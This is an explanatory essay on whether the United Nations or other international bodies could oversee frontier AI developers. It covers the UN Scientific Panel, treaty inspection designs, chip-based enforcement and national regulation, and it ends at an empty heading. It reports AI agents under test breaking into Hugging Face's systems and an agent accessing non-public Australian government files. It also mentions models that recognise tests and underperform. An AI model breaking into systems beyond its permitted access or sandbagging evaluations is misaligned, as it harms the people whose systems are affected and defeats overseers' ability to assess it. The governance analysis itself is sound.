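# Can the United Nations or other international bodies oversee frontier AI developers?

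## What overseeing an AI developer means and what the United Nations can do now

When an American company releases a new AI model and says it is safe, other governments have reason to ask whether that is true. Banks and hospitals in Chile, for example, may be using the model within weeks, and a criminal anywhere may be using it against them. Chile has no inspectors in California, and most of what its government can learn about the model's dangers comes from documents the company wrote. Under international oversight, the United Nations or another body set up by states would check such claims for Chile and every country in its position. Whether that is possible depends first on what the checking involves and who has the legal power to do it.

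*Frontier AI developers* are companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. A *safety claim* is a statement by such a developer about what its model can do, how the company tested it, what protects it against misuse, or how likely it is to cause serious harm. Examples are "This model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon" and "We tested it for three weeks before release". Many of these claims appear in a *system card*, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Even if a system card is long and candid, readers cannot tell from the text alone which tests the company left out.

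This problem is called *information asymmetry*, which means that the overseen party knows more than the overseer about its product or conduct. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, lists it first among the obstacles to assessing AI. The Panel writes that companies largely design the tests for their own models, and that government experts see mainly the data developers choose to share. The law compels some disclosures, but AI doesn't go through independent assessment comparable to that for medicines and aircraft. Without such assessment, the assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

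### The four tasks of oversight

*Oversight* means setting requirements for a developer, obtaining evidence about whether it meets them, judging that evidence, and enforcing the judgment. A body that can do one of these four tasks may have no part in the others.

Suppose the company claims that its model cannot break into a bank's network unless an expert guides it. Testing this claim requires a standard for what counts as passing, including which networks the model is tested on, how much guidance it gets, how many attempts it may make, and whether the testers may first switch off its safeguards. For now, the developers write that standard. The leading ones have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, as the Panel notes, but each company defines its own thresholds, and there is no common evaluation method or outside check.

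Then someone has to obtain evidence. The sources are the system card, which anyone can read, the company's unpublished test logs, its staff, and the model itself. An outsider can query the model through the public interface or, if the developer agrees, examine its internals. The kind of access limits what an overseer can find out. For example, researchers can train a classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into categories) on the numbers a model computes internally to predict whether the model is answering honestly. The Panel points out that independent assessors can do this with a closed model only if they get deeper access than the public has.

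Judging the evidence takes a different kind of capacity. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may then perform below their real ability, so a reassuring result can mean either that the model is harmless or that the test failed. In the Panel's view, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models at all. If the company sent the Chilean government its complete logs, the government might well be unable to tell what they proved.

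Enforcement is what follows an adverse judgment, such as an order to delay the release or repair the model, a fine, or exclusion from a market. An overseer without these powers can still be useful because a critical finding can embarrass a company or warn its customers, but the company decides how to respond.

*Verification* means checking a claim with evidence that does not depend on the word of the party making it. A body that has only system cards to read cannot verify them, however skillfully it judges them.

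### Five kinds of international body

States have already built several kinds of international body, mostly for other purposes, and these differ in which of the four tasks they can perform.

| Kind of body | Example | Sets a standard | Obtains evidence | Judges it | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | No | Published research | Yes, on the state of knowledge | No |
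| Diplomatic forum | The AI summits that began at Bletchley in 2023 | Voluntary declarations | No | No | No |
| Treaty agency with inspectors | International Atomic Energy Agency | Yes, within the treaty's terms | Yes, by inspection | Yes | Mostly by referral to other bodies |
| Network of national regulators | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Yes, for members to adopt | Through its members | Mostly through its members | Through its members |
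| Supranational regulator | European Commission | Yes | Yes, by legal demand | Yes | Yes, with fines |

Some of these entries need qualifying. A scientific panel can judge whether a type of safety test is reliable in general, but it will seldom be able to judge whether one company's claim about one model is true. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and they enter sites under agreements that states have accepted. If they find a breach, the agency reports it to its members and to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act.

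A network's strength depends on the powers its members hold at home. Bank supervisors on the Basel Committee agree on capital rules, and each then applies them under its own country's law. AI also has a network of *AI safety institutes*, government bodies that test advanced models, but most of these are not regulators. The UK AI Security Institute, probably the best known, tests models before release because the developers agree to it.

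Only the supranational regulator performs all four tasks itself. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents, evaluate the model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The rules apply to American developers because they offer their models in Europe. The Commission has these powers because the Union's 27 member states gave part of their law-making authority to common institutions, and the members of the United Nations have never done anything comparable.

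### What the United Nations has set up

The United Nations has a scientific panel and a diplomatic forum for AI. Both originate in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly established them through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote, so no government had to record its support or opposition.

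The main job the resolution gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to issue scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. It reviews what others have found, and the resolution makes no provision for it to run its own tests. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a gap in oversight but is not supposed to tell governments which law would close it. The resolution also limits the Panel's work to the non-military domain, although a frontier developer may sell much the same model to a bank and to a defence ministry.

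When the Panel first met in March 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres contrasted its scientific role with the policy-oriented work of an earlier UN advisory body, which had proposed creating the Panel (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

The selection rules are meant to make the Panel acceptable to governments while keeping it independent of them. The Secretary-General held an open call, which drew more than 2,600 candidates according to the United Nations (2026), and recommended 40 people. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the United States and China each have two. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised to take no instructions from any government or other source.

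The Panel's rules on ties to industry are looser than its publicity suggests. Its press release of 1 July 2026 describes the members as independent of any government, company or institution, but the resolution excludes only employees of the UN system. Everyone else, including company staff, must disclose conflicts of interest at nomination and afterwards, but the resolution contains no rule disqualifying anyone over a conflict. The General Assembly also invited the private sector to help fund the Panel, provided that contributions are made public. So far, no AI developer is among the listed donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one philanthropic fund.

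Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that panels like the UN's need both scientists free of political influence and governments that find the results usable. Institutions that lose this balance, he argues, lose their authority. His warning fits the UN panel, because governments appoint its members and it studies a handful of companies in two powerful countries.

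The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report covers seven domains, from the state of AI science to child safety, and spends only a few pages on the oversight of frontier developers. It says the institutions needed for independent assessment of capabilities and risks "remain embryonic". It also counts over 40 types of governance instrument in use and finds that they rarely measure real-world effects.

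When the Panel describes how companies set their risk thresholds, it cites the safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is proper in a review of existing research, but it means the Panel relies partly on developers' own accounts of their conduct, which is the asymmetry it complains of.

The first thematic brief of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, dated 21 September 2026, shows the same strength and limit. It deals with a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's announcement of the brief, reports the finding that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep more capable agents under control. A UN body thus published an unwelcome assessment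 of a named company's system soon after the incident, without needing any government's approval. But the Panel had no right to see OpenAI's logs or question its staff, so it had to rely on what the company and others published or agreed to share.

The Panel is easy to confuse with another review because one of its two Co-Chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also leads that review. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI for a process that the countries at the Bletchley summit started. The UN is one of many bodies that nominated advisers to the review. The review works as a scientific panel, though it isn't called one, and like the Panel it has no powers over developers.

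The diplomatic forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, and brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The topics listed in the resolution include safe and trustworthy systems, transparency and human oversight, as well as development, human rights and open-source software. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, choose the main themes and afterwards write their own non-binding summary.

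The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, whereas Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that all 193 member states took part. The recurring themes were the gap between countries with and without AI, the skills and computing power needed to close it, human rights, and the protection of children. CADE does not list inspection of developers among the themes.

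This probably reflects what most of the delegations came for. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the Dialogue's Co-Chairs, said before the meeting that the concentration of frontier developers in two countries left the others with many questions. In the interview published in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), he said that developing countries particularly fear being left behind. A government with that worry may care more about getting access to the model than about auditing its developer. UN officials presented the Dialogue as a complement to existing initiatives, not a step towards centralised governance, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

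The Dialogue is due to hold its next session in New York in May 2027 and to consider the Panel's first comprehensive report. Its Co-Chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These would inform a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue and on what terms.

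None of these arrangements lets the United Nations demand a document from an AI company, test a model without the company's agreement, or penalise anyone. The Chilean computer scientist Loreto Bravo sits on the Panel, but membership gives her no more right to a developer's test logs than any other reader of the system card has.

### Who can bind whom

Whether the UN could give itself stronger powers depends on which of its organs acts, because its founding treaty, the UN Charter, gives them very different authority.

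The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can discuss almost anything but can mostly only recommend. Its binding decisions concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget and the creation of subsidiary bodies. It used this power to establish the Panel and could use it again to widen the Panel's mandate, for example by asking it to test models that developers volunteer. It could not require developers to submit models, or require the United States or China to make them do so.

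The Security Council can issue orders that bind all UN member states, which agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. Once it has found a threat to international peace, it can impose measures on states that never consented to them. It used this power to reach private parties in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A similar resolution on frontier AI is legally conceivable, but it would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Those members include the United States and China, where nearly all the frontier developers are based.

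The Council has so far discussed AI in an open debate in September 2025 and again in September 2026. At the first, the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

The remaining route is a treaty, which is how agencies with inspectors are usually set up. With rare exceptions, a treaty binds only the states that join it. If more than a hundred other countries joined a treaty on AI inspection, a developer in California would not have to cooperate with its inspectors until the United States also joined and gave them a right of entry under American law.

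All these routes depend on the *host state*, the country whose law governs a developer or the data centres it uses. International law mostly creates duties for states, which then pass them on to the companies under their jurisdiction through statutes, licences and courts. Even when the Security Council puts a company on a sanctions list, it is national authorities and banks that freeze its assets. A developer can have more than one host state. If it has its headquarters in one country and trains its models in another, the first can grant or block access to its records and staff, and the second can do the same for its machines.

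One exception is the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. It signs contracts directly with companies and can fine them for violations. It can do so because a treaty put that part of the seabed under its control, though a company still needs a state to sponsor it. No treaty gives anybody similar control over AI models or data centres. An international body could also enter a developer's premises without a treaty if the developer invited it, but the developer would then set the terms of the visit and could end it.

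## The case for an international AI agency with powers of inspection

Supporters of an international AI agency want its inspectors to have a right of entry, so that they no longer need a developer's invitation. States would create this right by treaty and write it into their own laws. Supporters give much the same reasons for wanting an agency but disagree about whom it should inspect. Some would send its staff into the data centres where companies train their models, while others would send them only to the national regulators that supervise those companies.

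### Why national law may not be enough

A government can regulate the developers on its territory, but those developers' models may harm people in other countries. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI in summer 2026 could have attacked a company in almost any country. No member of the UN Security Council can contain such a threat alone, as Yoshua Bengio argued in a speech to the Council that September.

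The countries with the least influence over a model are often the least able to deal with an attack. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). At that summit, held in Bridgetown in November 2026, the Barbadian Prime Minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She said yes, and added that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Barbados can pass a law requiring companies to pay, but it would probably need an American court's help to collect the money.

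One careless developer can also keep the overall risk high, however careful the others are. In an invented example, nine developers each run a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing a disaster in a given year, and a tenth runs a one-in-five risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a disaster that year is about 21 per cent. If the nine careful developers removed their own risk completely, it would fall only to 20 per cent. A country that regulates its own developers well therefore gains little unless someone can also oversee the careless one. It may also lose business to countries with laxer rules, which is the race to the bottom that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

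The companies say that competition keeps them from slowing down. Bengio rejects this because the race is the product of their own choices, but he told the Council not to count on their choosing differently. The problem is harder for governments. Two governments might both prefer slowing down together to racing, but fear slowing down alone most of all. Each will then hold back only while it is confident that the other is doing the same. A promise is not enough, because a secret training run might bring a lasting advantage. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that agreements on AI need verification and cannot rely on goodwill. Both were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on extreme risks from AI.

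The reasoning fails for a government that wants to be ahead whatever its rival does. Inspectors could document its breach, but it might take a penalty to change its mind. Scher and Thiergart concede that the United States may not need an international agreement in the short term. If export controls on chips and tight security preserved the US lead, the country could control frontier development through domestic law.

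The remaining argument is about who takes part in decisions on AI. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to an expert report that GDN Online cites. In Geneva in July 2026, Guterres described AI as an experiment on societies that had not consented to it (United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In Bridgetown he said the most exposed countries should help shape decisions and not merely adapt to them (ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA*, 2026). He believes the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world.

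Some developers at least partly agree. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone (The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*.

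These arguments support different bodies. The United States and China could check each other under a bilateral agreement, which is the case Scher and Thiergart mainly have in mind. Barbados would be somewhat safer but would still have no say. An agency with nearly 200 members would give it a vote, though the two powers might then trust the inspectors less.

### What Bengio and Guterres ask for

Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. In most countries, a company can now train and release a model unless an authority finds a reason to stop it. Under licensing, the developer would instead have to satisfy independent experts that a system is safe to train, and later that it is safe to deploy. The check before training matters because a model can do harm before any customer has used it, as happened at Hugging Face.

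Bengio also wants compulsory liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to examine developers closely. Companies would have to report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting system. Bengio did not tell the Council who should issue the licences or propose an inspection agency, and national regulators could do most of what he described. But he also said that no country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and a national regulator is poorly placed to enforce that against its own government.

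Guterres asked for something looser than an inspection agency. At Bridgetown he called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot yet do these things. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from them, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Its "oversight" could therefore consist of national institutes running similar tests, without any UN inspector.

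The governments of Finland and Norway have come closer to proposing an agency. Their joint statement of 21 September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), had the support of 32 states and the European Commission by November. The signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

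Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally favours a similar body within the UN, but he left its form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN (InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026)). The statement is not binding and doesn't define the thresholds (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). Crossing a threshold would also trigger only a meeting of states, which is a much weaker measure than an inspection.

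The UN had looked at international institutions for AI before. When the High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report in September 2024, the Secretary-General, who had set up the body, recalled serious concerns that a few countries and companies held the power over AI (United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*). States later created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but neither has inspectors.

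### The main designs

Researchers have gone into more detail than the diplomats. Their designs differ most in whom they inspect and in what a breach would cost.

| Design | Who is inspected | What triggers a check | Who judges | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency on the nuclear model | Developers and their largest data centres | The size of a training run or data centre | The agency, alongside national regulators | National penalties, such as halting the run |
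| Jurisdictional certification | National regulators | A review of the country's certificate | The certifying organisation | Loss of the certificate, then of trade |
| Agency with a chips agreement | Developers, data centres and the chip trade | As for the agency, plus transfers of chips | The agency | No further exports of advanced chips to the country |
| Limit on large training runs | Sites that hold AI chips | Possession of enough chips | The governments in the agreement | Left for governments to negotiate |

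### Inspecting the developers

OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA in May 2023, and Guterres and the Pope backed the idea that year. Belfield (2024), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, says in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that nobody had worked out the idea in detail. The paper designs an International AI Agency with three tasks taken from the IAEA: writing standards, monitoring compliance, and helping members share in the technology's benefits. The third task gives countries without a frontier developer a reason to join, because they would get help with skills and computing power in return for accepting the agency's rules.

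National regulators would do most of the daily work. A company would have to notify its government before starting a very large training run. Belfield takes the threshold for "very large" from laws and draft laws of the time, which set it at about 10²⁶ operations of *compute*, the processing power used to train a model. Governments use compute as a proxy for danger because they can measure it before training, whereas they often learn what a model can do only afterward.

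The company would then submit a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. During training, the data centre would report how it was using its chips. Before release, a government institute or another independent body would test the model, and the regulator could demand more tests or stronger protections. If a company trained a model without giving notice, the regulator should halt the run and could impose sanctions.

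The international agency would write common standards and check that countries complied with them. Its staff would start by comparing a company's promises with what it had published and what independent testers had found. Remote monitoring of chips could follow. Eventually, inspectors would enter the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. The size of a site would be enough to justify an inspection, even without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Because inspectors would look at only a few racks, they would learn little about a company's trade secrets.

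Critics of the nuclear comparison say that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957, when the IAEA began work, but do not agree about the danger of AI. Belfield replies that testing will produce the evidence governments lack. That may be too hopeful, because two governments can interpret the same test result differently if one expects to profit from the model.

Another criticism is that AI is software and leaves inspectors nothing to count. This is true of a finished model, but a training run takes enormous numbers of chips and as much electricity as a city. Belfield's answer therefore holds only while dangerous models need huge data centres, and he says the scheme would be much less compelling if more efficient methods removed that need. The scheme also could not control a model that someone had already stolen or published. Other critics call the IAEA itself a failure.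 Belfield disagrees, and the agency's inspection record can be used to test the claim.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Under *jurisdictional certification*, an international body certifies a country's regulation of its firms rather than inspecting the firms itself. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed such a body, an International AI Organisation, in 2023, with trade penalties for countries that fall short. Belfield compares it with the international organisations for aviation and shipping and with the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. The Task Force reviews each country's laws and how well it applies them, and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier.

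In a hypothetical example of how the system might work, a company wants to train a model called Plover. Its host state belongs to the organisation and has passed a law that meets the minimum standards, so the company applies to the national regulator for a licence. The regulator reads the company's safety case, asks for changes and grants the licence. After training, the regulator approves the release, and Plover goes on sale in Chile. The Chilean government admits Plover without testing it because the host state holds a valid certificate.

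Two years later the organisation sends assessors to review that certificate. They visit the regulator's offices but not the company's. They read the law, pull a sample of licence files and ask the staff how they reached their decisions. Plover's file shows that the regulator relied on the company's own summary of its tests and ran none itself, as do several others. The organisation gives the host state a year to hire testers and reopen the licences. The state's government doesn't want to hold back its leading company and does very little.

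The organisation then withdraws the certificate, and the other members apply the penalty under their own trade laws. Chile closes its market to AI products from that country. Plover and a careful competitor from the same country both lose their Chilean customers, even though nobody has shown that Plover is dangerous.

A penalty on every company in the country gives the careful ones a reason to press their government for a better regulator. The scheme also keeps foreign inspectors out of a country's most valuable laboratories, so governments may find it easier to accept. But the assessors know only what the regulator knows. If the company had misled the regulator about Plover, the assessors might have found nothing wrong with its file. The process is also slow, and Plover would have been on the market for three years before anything happened to it.

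The threat of a ban is much weaker against a large country than a small one. Chilean banks that had built their systems on Plover would suffer from the ban, and a host state with a big economy could retaliate. According to Belfield, inspecting firms and certifying countries lie on a spectrum, so an agency could do some of both. It might certify most countries by reviewing documents and reserve inspections for the few that host frontier developers.

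### Using chips as the penalty

Belfield proposes to address the problem of penalties by pairing the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept the IAEA's *safeguards* (accounting and inspections). Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the AI agency had found compliant. A country that lost its supply could regain it by complying again.

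Chips suit this purpose because few companies can make them. Each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. According to Belfield, the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also become obsolete so quickly that stockpiling would not protect a country for long.

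The agreement would start with a register of advanced chips, each with its own identity number. Reports from six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to begin. Auditors would then make random checks that chips were where the register listed them, and the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be held responsible. Manufacturers might later build in features that reveal a chip's location or let the authorities disable the chip. Members would wait until all this was done before cutting off countries that stayed outside the agency.

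The scheme's other two institutions are the national regulation already described and a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at a few heavily guarded sites. Belfield thinks such a project would be safer and more legitimate than one led by a single state or by large technology companies.

Belfield acknowledges several drawbacks. Countries would have more reason to smuggle chips or build their own industry. Those without an approved regulator, perhaps Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, could resent a group that decides who may have advanced AI, much as some states resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China would probably stay outside, and Belfield considers an agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could not let the United States and China check each other, as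 the argument about rivals requires.

The penalty would also be hard to use against the United States, where most frontier developers are based. It works against countries that import chips, but the United States is the leading power among the suppliers. If the agency found an American regulator inadequate, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to withhold chips or machinery from the country they rely on for their defence, and they seem unlikely to do so.

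### Checking a ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty to halt the development of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Inspectors enforcing such a ban would have to search for projects that someone might be hiding, because every government would declare that it had none. In a licensing scheme, by contrast, a developer presents a model and argues that it is safe.

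A 2024 study by Scher and Thiergart, separate from the draft treaty, sets out how governments could check one another's compliance with a simpler rule, a limit on the size of training runs. Each government would first declare its AI chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Operators would then record how the chips were used, and inspectors would check whether the unexplained working time was enough for a forbidden run.

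Inspectors would choose which sites to monitor based on the chips there, without waiting for a tip-off. These might include fairly small sites, since a government could cheat by spreading one training run across many of them. Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers could reveal violations that counting chips would miss.

In this design, governments judge for themselves whether the others are keeping their word. The study covers detection but not enforcement. A limit on size is also a crude substitute for judging danger. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case before dangerous development went ahead, but that the science of AI safety isn't yet good enough for anyone to say what such a case should contain.

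### How long an agency would take to build

Developers release new models every few months, but treaty agencies grow slowly. The IAEA's safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states didn't settle on the model agreement for its inspections until thirteen years after it was founded. Belfield accepts that an AI regime could take years or decades, so he proposes a five-stage plan whose first steps need no treaty.

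AI safety institutes would first test the newest models. They would then share their data and methods, and whatever they agreed on and wrote into national rules would in effect be an international standard. Third, governments would use the AI summits to agree on which capabilities call for which precautions, ideally with a permanent secretariat to follow up on promises between meetings. Monitoring would come fourth, starting with published documents. Trial inspections of data centres would come last.

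The institutes test models and work together in a network, so the plan has partly begun. Belfield expects each stage to create pressure for the next, as governments try to close loopholes and stop others from undercutting them. But political changes can also weaken the plan. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2023 American executive order that Belfield had counted among its foundations.

Some inspections could start sooner than this order suggests. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in, whereas most of the more sophisticated methods need years of development. The delay for these simpler inspections is mainly political, and a serious accident might shorten it. But the science of testing whether a particular model is safe is still at an early stage, and a treaty would not speed it up. An agency that opened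 next year could probably report where the declared chips were well before it could judge whether to trust a developer's system card.

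## The case for national regulators and coalitions of states

Many governments either do not want an international AI agency or do not want to wait for one. The United States argues that each state should govern AI under its own laws and answer to its own people for the results. Britain wants willing states to agree on common standards and apply them at home, without a UN treaty. The European Union already has legal power over developers based outside its territory, so its record gives some idea of what a regulator above the national level can do.

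### Why the United States rejects a global regulator

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, presented the American case to the UN Security Council in September 2025 and again a year later. At the later meeting he said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express, and he wanted the UN to help countries share good practice and build their own capacity. His point about expertise has some force, because an agency of nearly 200 members would give votes to many governments that could not understand the evidence.

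He also argued from accountability. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and he told the other delegations to do the same for their own people (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). Americans who think Congress has handled AI badly can vote its members out, but they could not vote out the head of an international agency.

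In 2025 Kratsios argued mostly that broad overregulation stifles useful innovation. He said it also encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest" (United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*). He described worry about "existential risks", or threats to humanity's survival, as an ideological fixation. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects this scepticism with the American stance on global rules, since a government that doubts the largest dangers will see less need for an agency to prevent them. In 2026 Kratsios said the United States was advancing frontier AI safely and saw no reason to pause it (Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*).

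Opponents of a global body can also argue that it would give rivals leverage. This argument draws more on what Trump told the General Assembly the day before, when he described AI as a race with China that the United States must win. If an agency could delay an American model, China would have a motive to use its vote, or its nationals among the inspectors, to cause a delay.

The United States offers other countries its technology in place of a regulator. At a summit in India in February 2026, Kratsios defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people" (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Under an American export programme, countries would build on American technology and keep their sensitive data at home. This would give them sovereignty over their data, but if Chile ran an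 American model on its own servers, it would still rely on the developer's word about what the model could do.

The policy leaves some room for cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the administration was still talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

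Russia also prefers national control. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that people must keep control of AI and that each state should decide how. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and to proceed by consensus, which would let any one government block a decision.

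The United States objects partly to international regulation that the UN has not proposed. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, replied in 2025 that regulation remains a matter for sovereign jurisdictions (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). The objection applies better to the agency that Finland and Norway have since asked the UN to explore.

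### What a host state can do, and for whom

A host state can act on its developers faster and more forcefully than any existing international body. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The episode counts against the idea that the US government will always protect its companies. But foreign customers also lost access to the models, and their governments had no vote in the decision.

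American oversight may also become more formal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. The current accord is voluntary, and the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work.

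Kratsios's point about expertise is awkward for his own government. The American counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). American officials may have other experts, such as those in the national laboratories. Still, if understanding has to come before governing, this is a small sum for the country with the most frontier developers. For a country like Chile, which could hardly build a full testing institute alone, the same argument could support pooling experts with other countries.

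The accountability argument fails when the harm falls on people abroad. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australians do not elect the officials who could have regulated OpenAI. If Australia followed Kratsios's advice and passed its own law, it could punish the intrusion or restrict OpenAI's products, but it could not send anyone to California to see how the company controls its agents.

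Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* applies the same objection to larger dangers. Kratsios did not explain how guarding American sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic engineered abroad with the help of AI, or from a cyberweapon that copies itself across borders. The United States would presumably want to know what other countries' laboratories are doing, which is hard if no state admits inspectors.

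A national regulator also has a reason to be lenient. If it delays a leading company's model, most of the economic harm falls on its own country, while much of the benefit goes to foreigners. Its government may defend the company against other regulators. When the European Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A regulator under that government would have difficulty publishing a finding that supported a European penalty.

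### Britain's plan for the G20

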